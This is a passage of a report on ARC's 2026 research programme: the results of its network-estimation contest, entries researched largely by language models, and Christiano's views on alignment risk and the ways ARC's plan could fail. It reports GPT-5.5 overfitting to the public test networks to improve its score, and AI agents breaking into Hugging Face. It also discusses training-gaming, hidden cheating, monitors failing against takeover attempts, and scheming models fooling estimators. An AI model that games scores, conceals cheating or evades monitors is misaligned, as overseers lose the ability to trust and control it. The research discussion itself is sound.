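| Team Puffi's main entry | $9.1\times10^{-8}$ | 7 |
| Leading entry, method unpublished | $1.8\times10^{-8}$ | 35 |

Two entries with scores far below these disappeared from the leaderboard in the final rescore. No published technique could account for their accuracy.

Team Puffi's main entry has the best valid score of any method described in the census. Like several others, it runs the network on carefully chosen inputs instead of random ones. These networks add no constants, so doubling the input doubles every value in the network. A formula can therefore account for the input's length, and the method only has to sample its direction. Team Puffi used 129 sets of 256 perpendicular lines and took both directions along each line, for a total of 66,048 directions. The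 sets are spread so evenly that each line in one set makes the same angle with every line in the others. In the team's tests, random inputs gave nearly three times the squared error. The team also saved computation by skipping units that were almost always zero.

Its entry also has a mechanistic part. A version of cumulant propagation estimates the averages at the ninth layer. The program compares these estimates with the sampled averages, works out how much any difference would affect the last layer, and corrects for part of that effect. This reduced the final squared error by about 18 per cent, which suggests that mechanistic estimates can be useful as a correction even at a depth where, used alone, they do worse than sampling.

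The leading entry's squared error was about a fifth that of methods using these directions. Another contestant, kaileh57, gave a computer-assisted proof that, for an idealized very wide network, no fixed set of the same number of directions with positive weights could do noticeably better than these. If the proof is right, the leader probably did something else, such as adapting the directions or their weights to each network. That might involve the kind of structural insight ARC wants, but nobody can tell until the leader publishes the method.

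### How ARC's algorithm compared

ARC's algorithm did badly because the networks were deep, as ARC's analysis had predicted. One contestant found that the gain from the third-order version fell from a factor of 46 with 4 layers to 1.3 with 32. On 30 networks that Team Puffi tested, the evenly spread directions gave a squared error about 35 times smaller than the third-order version, without adjusting for how much computation each used.

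Team Puffi's mechanistic entry improved on ARC's sampling-free method. At each layer, it rebuilds a compressed form of the fourth-order correlations from at most four patterns instead of tracking them in full. Its error was 77 per cent lower than the third-order version of ARC's method and 48 per cent lower than the fourth-order version, with roughly 1/200 of the latter's computation. Its error was still about eight times that of the method using evenly spread directions.

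Another contestant, trim_qewas, tested how much a program could gain from more accurate covariances by giving it the *true* means and covariances at every layer. It would still have placed only about fifth on the leaderboard.

The size of the budget also matters. At the width and depth used in Phase 1, jamesrahenry found that a simple analytic method was about as accurate as sampling when the budget was only about 512 runs' worth of computation. A sampler with 65,000 runs is far more accurate, while extra computation does not reduce the analytic method's error. These results do not refute the matching sampling principle, because a better mechanistic method may exist.

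Phase 2 uses wider and shallower networks to make cumulant propagation more competitive. It also has stricter rules on counting operations, after one contestant disclosed that his best public score depended on an error in the counting software. When the phase opened, AIcrowd was still re-evaluating the Phase 1 entries on private networks. Phase 2 closes on 17 October 2026, and according to a participant, the winners will be announced on 15 November.

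### Entries researched by language models

ARC held the contest partly to find out what language models could do, and it encouraged contestants to use them. Several contestants left nearly all the work to the models. violeta wrote that the models did almost all of the research, idea generation and experiments. A participant who discussed the census said of his own contribution, "I was kind of worthless this phase 1". andrei_bulzan used billions of tokens and submitted an 82-page report without editing any code by hand.

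The models produced competitive entries, but people had to check how they did it. In violeta's project, GPT-5.5 improved its score by fitting the program to the public test networks, which a second model found when violeta asked it to investigate a suspicious improvement. In an entry that lists Claude Opus 5 as a co-author, the central component used 61 per cent of the computation but had almost no effect on the predictions. Andrei_bulzan suggested that contestants may have arrived at similar methods because they used similar models.

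This bears on ARC's plan to automate its own technical work, for which it began recruiting a lead in August. ARC says it can now make progress on some of its core problems by improving a well-defined score, a kind of work language models are getting better at. It was unsure whether it would learn anything general from entries written mostly by models. The Phase 1 score rewarded sampling, so the models and their users largely improved sampling. An automated search could also try to improve a similar score for AlgZoo's 432-parameter network, but ARC would still have to check whether the resulting estimate used the network's structure or had only been fitted to many similar networks.

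## How insiders and outsiders judge the programme in 2026

Paul Christiano returned to ARC as executive director in August 2026 and planned to spend most of the next six months on its research. From 2024 to 2026 he was head of safety at the US government's main AI agency, now called the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, and he still advises it one day a week. In September he joined the board of OpenAI's non-profit and its Safety and Security Committee, which oversees safety practices across OpenAI. Axios' *OpenAI adds AI safety official to its board* (2026) reports that he also joined the company's board, but the OpenAI Foundation describes him as a non-voting observer on that board.

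Christiano, who designed much of ARC's agenda and now recruits people to work on it, thinks it will probably fail. He considers it worth doing because it might still work if more common alignment methods don't.

### A plan for when other methods fail

When he announced his return, Christiano gave existing methods a 20 to 30 per cent chance of "breaking down" before AI becomes broadly superhuman. He means that developers could no longer get competitive work out of an AI system without it taking over. His main worry is training-gaming, in which a model does whatever training is most likely to reward. If developers penalize the cheating they notice, the model may learn to hide it instead of stopping.

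He divides most alignment research into three kinds, and thinks the methods within each could all fail together:

- Some researchers adjust training so that good behaviour carries over to new situations. If capable models end up training-gaming however developers set up the details, none of these adjustments will work.
- Others monitor models and block attempts to take control. This breaks down once people can't recognize a malicious action even when another AI points it out.
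- Others try to detect misalignment, but a developer who finds it may have no way to fix it.

Slowing down AI development would then allow time for a new approach, but probably months or years rather than decades. Christiano thinks a four-year delay is less likely than not. AI systems could help with the research, but he expects people to be busy with immediate threats and have little time to check unfamiliar ideas, so he wants to do some of the thinking now.

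Christiano doubts that researchers would learn much if they instead waited to see how current methods fail. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. He thinks a model that tried to take over the US government could be doing much the same thing with more ability, so researchers might learn nothing new from that failure about how to prevent it.

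In the discussion of his announcement, he conceded a strong argument against working at ARC. Existing methods may be good enough in principle, but an AI could still take over because developers apply them badly. ARC's research would then matter less than applying those methods carefully. He thinks this scenario is fairly likely, and that technical people should by default work on reducing that risk.

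One commenter thought he was too generous to existing methods. The commenter said that no deployed alignment technique has a chance of scaling much further, and that most work in the field consists of adjusting the tasks and rewards used in training. If the commenter is right, the world needs a backup plan more, but ARC's plan is no more likely to work.

Christiano appeared gloomier in a November interview. Patel (2026), in *Paul Christiano*, summarizes his view as follows. Better grading and fixes for cheating will help for the next few generations of models, but no single current approach has better than even odds of letting people control superintelligence. This doesn't necessarily conflict with his August estimate. If two independent approaches each had a 45 per cent chance, the chance that at least one worked would be

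$$1-0.55^2\approx0.70.$$

But Christiano thinks the approaches tend to fail together, so having several helps less than this calculation implies. Patel adds that the hope is for AI systems to work out a solution while they are rapidly improving. Christiano had argued in August that such help would not make preparation irrelevant.

### The two bets

Christiano says that ARC's plan to predict harm from explanations, and train models to lower it, depends mainly on two bets.

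One of the programme's bets is that all computational phenomena have good explanations. Suppose someone simulates billiard balls and finds that they spend more time on one side of the table than expected. People have nearly always managed to explain such surprises with calculations that roughly agree with the experiment. Nobody can yet do this for a language model, but Christiano believes that the model differs from the billiard table only in being more complicated, and he thinks the bet is very likely correct.

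The other bet is that explaining a phenomenon isn't much harder than finding it. Mathematicians working by hand have found thousands of interesting patterns and reliably explained them. Gradient descent now finds far more complicated patterns, so perhaps it could also find their explanations. Christiano gives this less than a 50% chance and calls it the much riskier bet.

The history of mathematics is limited evidence here, because mathematicians can choose which patterns to study and skip those they can't explain, while ARC would have to explain whatever training produced. ARC's own experience so far is discouraging, since it has still not explained the 432-parameter network in AlgZoo, which came from training. However, ARC has mostly worked on such networks by hand, and the bet is about an automated search that doesn't exist yet.

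Christiano gives ARC roughly a 10 per cent chance of achieving its most ambitious goals before broadly superhuman AI makes its researchers' work obsolete. He sets three conditions for success. ARC must find explanations of trained models automatically and efficiently. Its methods must also work on models that have learned from real-world data. And the explanations must give estimates as accurate as ARC is aiming for, including on questions that sampling can't settle.

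This target is more demanding than the two bets alone. If the first bet had a 90 per cent chance of succeeding and the second 45 per cent, the chance of both succeeding would be about 40 per cent. The lower figure also has to account for the deadline and everything else that could go wrong, and Christiano may put the second bet's chances well below 45 per cent.

The deadline may be close. In his November interview with Patel, he put the chance of superintelligence within a year at about one in three if developers do not slow down. BetaKit's *AI development unlikely to slow anytime soon, OpenAI Foundation board member says* (2026) quotes him as seeing no evidence that progress will slow in the next four years.

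His estimate of ARC's chances had hardly changed by October. According to BetaKit's *Pioneering safety researcher Paul Christiano unpacks AI's "dangerous moment"*, he put them closer to 10 per cent than 50 per cent. He said the research might become useful but probably wouldn't fundamentally change people's ability to control AI.

He still thinks the work is worthwhile because the stakes are so high. He estimates that ARC's work over the next few years would reduce the risk of an AI takeover by a couple of per cent of its current level, for instance from 20 to 19.6 per cent. To see how this could come about, suppose that success would halve the risk, and that the work done now raises the chance of success by 4 percentage points. The reduction would be

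$$0.20\times0.5\times0.04=0.004,$$

or 0.4 percentage points. The halving and the 4 points are only illustrative. Christiano says that success would cut the risk "by a lot", but doesn't give a figure.

He adds that if every safety project with similar resources were as promising as ARC, some would succeed. Ten independent projects with a 10 per cent chance each would have about a 65 per cent chance of at least one success. This is a reason for funders to support several projects that are each unlikely to succeed, provided they don't all depend on the same assumption.

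### What the percentages can tell a reader

In 2025, after leaving ARC, David Matolcsi reported that its staff put their chance of success at 10 to 20 per cent. He put it at about zero, because he saw no promising approach to several problems the plan had to solve, including how to treat facts a model has simply learned.

Christiano's 10 per cent is at the bottom of the range Matolcsi reported, but this doesn't show that ARC has become less hopeful. Matolcsi's range was for the 2025 plan, which ARC has since changed, and Christiano's figure depends on his own three conditions and a deadline. The people at ARC are also self-selected, since anyone who thinks the chance is near zero has little reason to stay.

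These percentages record how confident someone feels and do not come from a count of similar projects. Christiano has described his estimates of the risk from AI in the same way. In a footnote to *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board*, Christiano (2026) put the risk of losing control of AI over the next year at 4 per cent. He said that such numbers express his beliefs and roughly how big he thinks the problem is, and he did not claim to have a model that produces precise or stable estimates. ARC's chances are no easier to calculate than the risk of an AI takeover, and Christiano said in the lectures he published with Wiblin that there is no set of comparable cases from which to work out that risk.

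The wording can also hide a good deal of uncertainty. In November, Christiano told Patel that the risk over the next year was more like 10 per cent than 1 per cent. That could express the same belief as the 4 per cent in September, because 4 is four times 1 but 10 is only two and a half times 4, which makes 4 closer to 10 in terms of ratios.

The outcome would also do little to settle who was right. Christiano's estimate implies a 90 per cent chance of failure, and Matolcsi's implies nearly 100 per cent, so failure would favour Matolcsi's estimate by a ratio of only 10 to 9. Success would be very strong evidence against Matolcsi's estimate, but it is unlikely even on Christiano's.

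The difference between a 10 per cent chance of success and no chance matters a great deal to someone deciding whether to join ARC or fund it. Christiano's argument about the stakes works at 10 per cent and would still have some force at 1 per cent, but it has none at zero. Readers can judge the two estimates by the reasons behind them and by whether ARC meets its intermediate goals, though they can't check either number directly.

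### What would show that ARC is failing

Christiano says ARC is now making a specific technical bet that evidence could prove wrong. He thinks that if the bet is going to fail, there is a significant chance ARC will find out within 6 to 12 months, between February and August 2027.

He has said that explaining the AlgZoo networks would be one sign of progress. ARC also wants methods that scale as well as training does, and Christiano says it is prepared to give up on any that don't. A method that explained one small network but needed a hundred times more computation each time the network doubled in size would therefore count as a failure.

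Asked about chess programs, Christiano described another route. Stockfish, one of the strongest, uses a small neural network to evaluate positions. ARC would begin without the network, by estimating how often White wins from a given position if both sides play random moves. It would try to be more accurate than simulating random games. Christiano thinks this is probably very tractable, with an algorithm about as simple as the rules of chess. The next step would be to explain why the network's evaluations are correlated with the winner of those random games. He thinks that would be perhaps half the work of explaining a language model.

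Matolcsi has a similar test, which is whether a single method can explain several small networks. A result like that within the next year would change opinions far more than another round of estimates, although neither man has said exactly how much it would change his figure.

### One notion of explanation

Dmitry Vaintrob, who had extended one of ARC's results about random graphs, argued in 2024 that too much of the agenda depends on a universal notion of explanation. If a chess program needs a very different kind of explanation from a model that writes poetry, a language that covers both may not exist, or may be too general to be useful.

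The matching sampling principle, which ARC adopted the following year, partly answers this because it allows a different estimator for each architecture. ARC's successful algorithms do differ from one problem to the next. But one language model can play chess and write poetry with the same weights, so ARC still needs an estimator that can handle very different kinds of structure at once, and a single search procedure that can find all those kinds of structure.

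Supporters of ambitious interpretability, who want to understand networks completely, have less reason to object to ARC's goal. One of them welcomed Christiano's return and argued that the field was wrong to largely give up on such work. Christiano says he likes their approach, which he considers similar to ARC's, but he thinks ARC's is significantly more likely to succeed. He also doubts that any existing interpretability method can explain the AlgZoo networks to ARC's standard.

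### Whether alignment can be read off a computation

Another commenter raised an objection that would apply even if ARC could explain every network perfectly. Whether an AI is aligned depends on what people want and on the situation, neither of which can be determined from the AI's weights. Similarly, whether an employee did what a manager intended depends on the purpose of the request, whether the manager was mistaken, how the work affected other people, and whether the employee could have asked for clarification. A complete account of what happened in the employee's brain would leave most of these questions unanswered.

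The commenter accepted that explanations could give strong assurance about narrower questions, such as whether a system looked at data it shouldn't have or took an irreversible step without permission. But someone still has to decide which questions matter. Another reader suggested that ARC might be solving "inner" alignment (whether a model pursues the goal its developers set) while leaving open what that goal should be.

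Christiano's replies to other readers show how he would deal with part of this problem. He thinks an estimator should give a chess model a lower chance of winning a particular game when the model isn't trying, because trying is one of the causes of winning, though he doesn't expect the estimator ever to output that the model "isn't trying". Similarly, developers could ask how likely it is that something would look horribly wrong if they investigated an incident. The estimate should rise sharply when a model starts trying to take over.

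This would miss a takeover that investigators couldn't recognize. Developers could instead ask what they would find if they shut down every AI and investigated at the most damning moment. Christiano thinks being able to answer such questions would be a huge advance, but still far from bulletproof. To go further, ARC would have to define the presence of a diamond as whatever causes the usual pattern in the cameras and other sensors. Christiano has some ideas about why this might work but no complete account, so this part of the original ELK problem remains open.

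Critics are right that ARC's mathematics can't choose the goals, which ARC treats as a separate question. Their objection is less damaging to the plan to prevent takeovers, because people who disagree about what a good assistant should do may still agree that it shouldn't seize control of a government. ARC only needs them to agree on a question whose answer would reveal such an attempt.

A further objection is that a model might learn to fool the explanation just as it might learn to fool its human graders. Christiano replies that a loss based only on behaviour can't distinguish two models that give the same outputs in training. A mechanistic loss could. In its simplest form it might be

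$$\text{training loss}+\lambda\,\mathbb{G}\big(\text{chance of harm in new situations}\mid\pi\big),$$

where $\pi$ is the explanation, $\mathbb{G}$ the estimator and $\lambda$ the weight given to safety. Two models with the same outputs in training would receive different penalties if the estimator found that one of them would cause harm elsewhere.

This makes it harder for a model to conceal harmful behaviour, but only if the estimator is reliable. Training against a flawed estimator could favour models whose harmful behaviour it underestimates. Christiano says ARC would have to examine any such algorithm assuming that a scheming model was trying to get a low loss. Nobody can complete that analysis until ARC has an algorithm for trained networks.

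Other readers asked about systems that keep learning after release, and about misuse. ARC plans to build the explanation during training, so if a model's weights kept changing while people used it, ARC would presumably have to keep updating the explanation. As for misuse, developers might use a compact explanation of how a model performs a difficult task to build more capable models more cheaply.

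### Whether anyone uses the methods

ARC doesn't yet have a method that a developer could use to explain a deployed model. There appears to be no public report of a developer or independent evaluator basing a safety decision on one of ARC's mechanistic estimates. Christiano sits on OpenAI's safety committee, but that isn't evidence that OpenAI uses the estimates this way. His statement on joining the board is about oversight, slowing down where necessary, sharing evidence and setting common standards.

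Other research groups have taken up ARC's questions more than its methods. Some have tested their own anomaly detectors on language models altered for the purpose, and others have built on ARC's task of estimating how likely rare outputs are. These projects might lead to useful tools even if ARC never finds the explanations it wants, but they do not show that its mechanistic estimates work on large trained networks.

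An outsider who had been working on ARC's contest claims to have gone further than ARC on AlgZoo. This person says a new tool calculates the accuracy of the 432-parameter network from its weights. In a summary written by a language model, the tool's result and the sampling estimate are both 0.953019. Such close agreement is suspicious, because sampling would need about 45 billion runs to bring its typical error down to one in a million. The two figures may well come from the same set of test inputs. If the tool sorts the mistakes in that set into types and adds them up, it will always get the right total, whether or not the types explain anything. The code was private when its author described it, so other researchers could not check whether the tool does this or calculates the accuracy from the weights.
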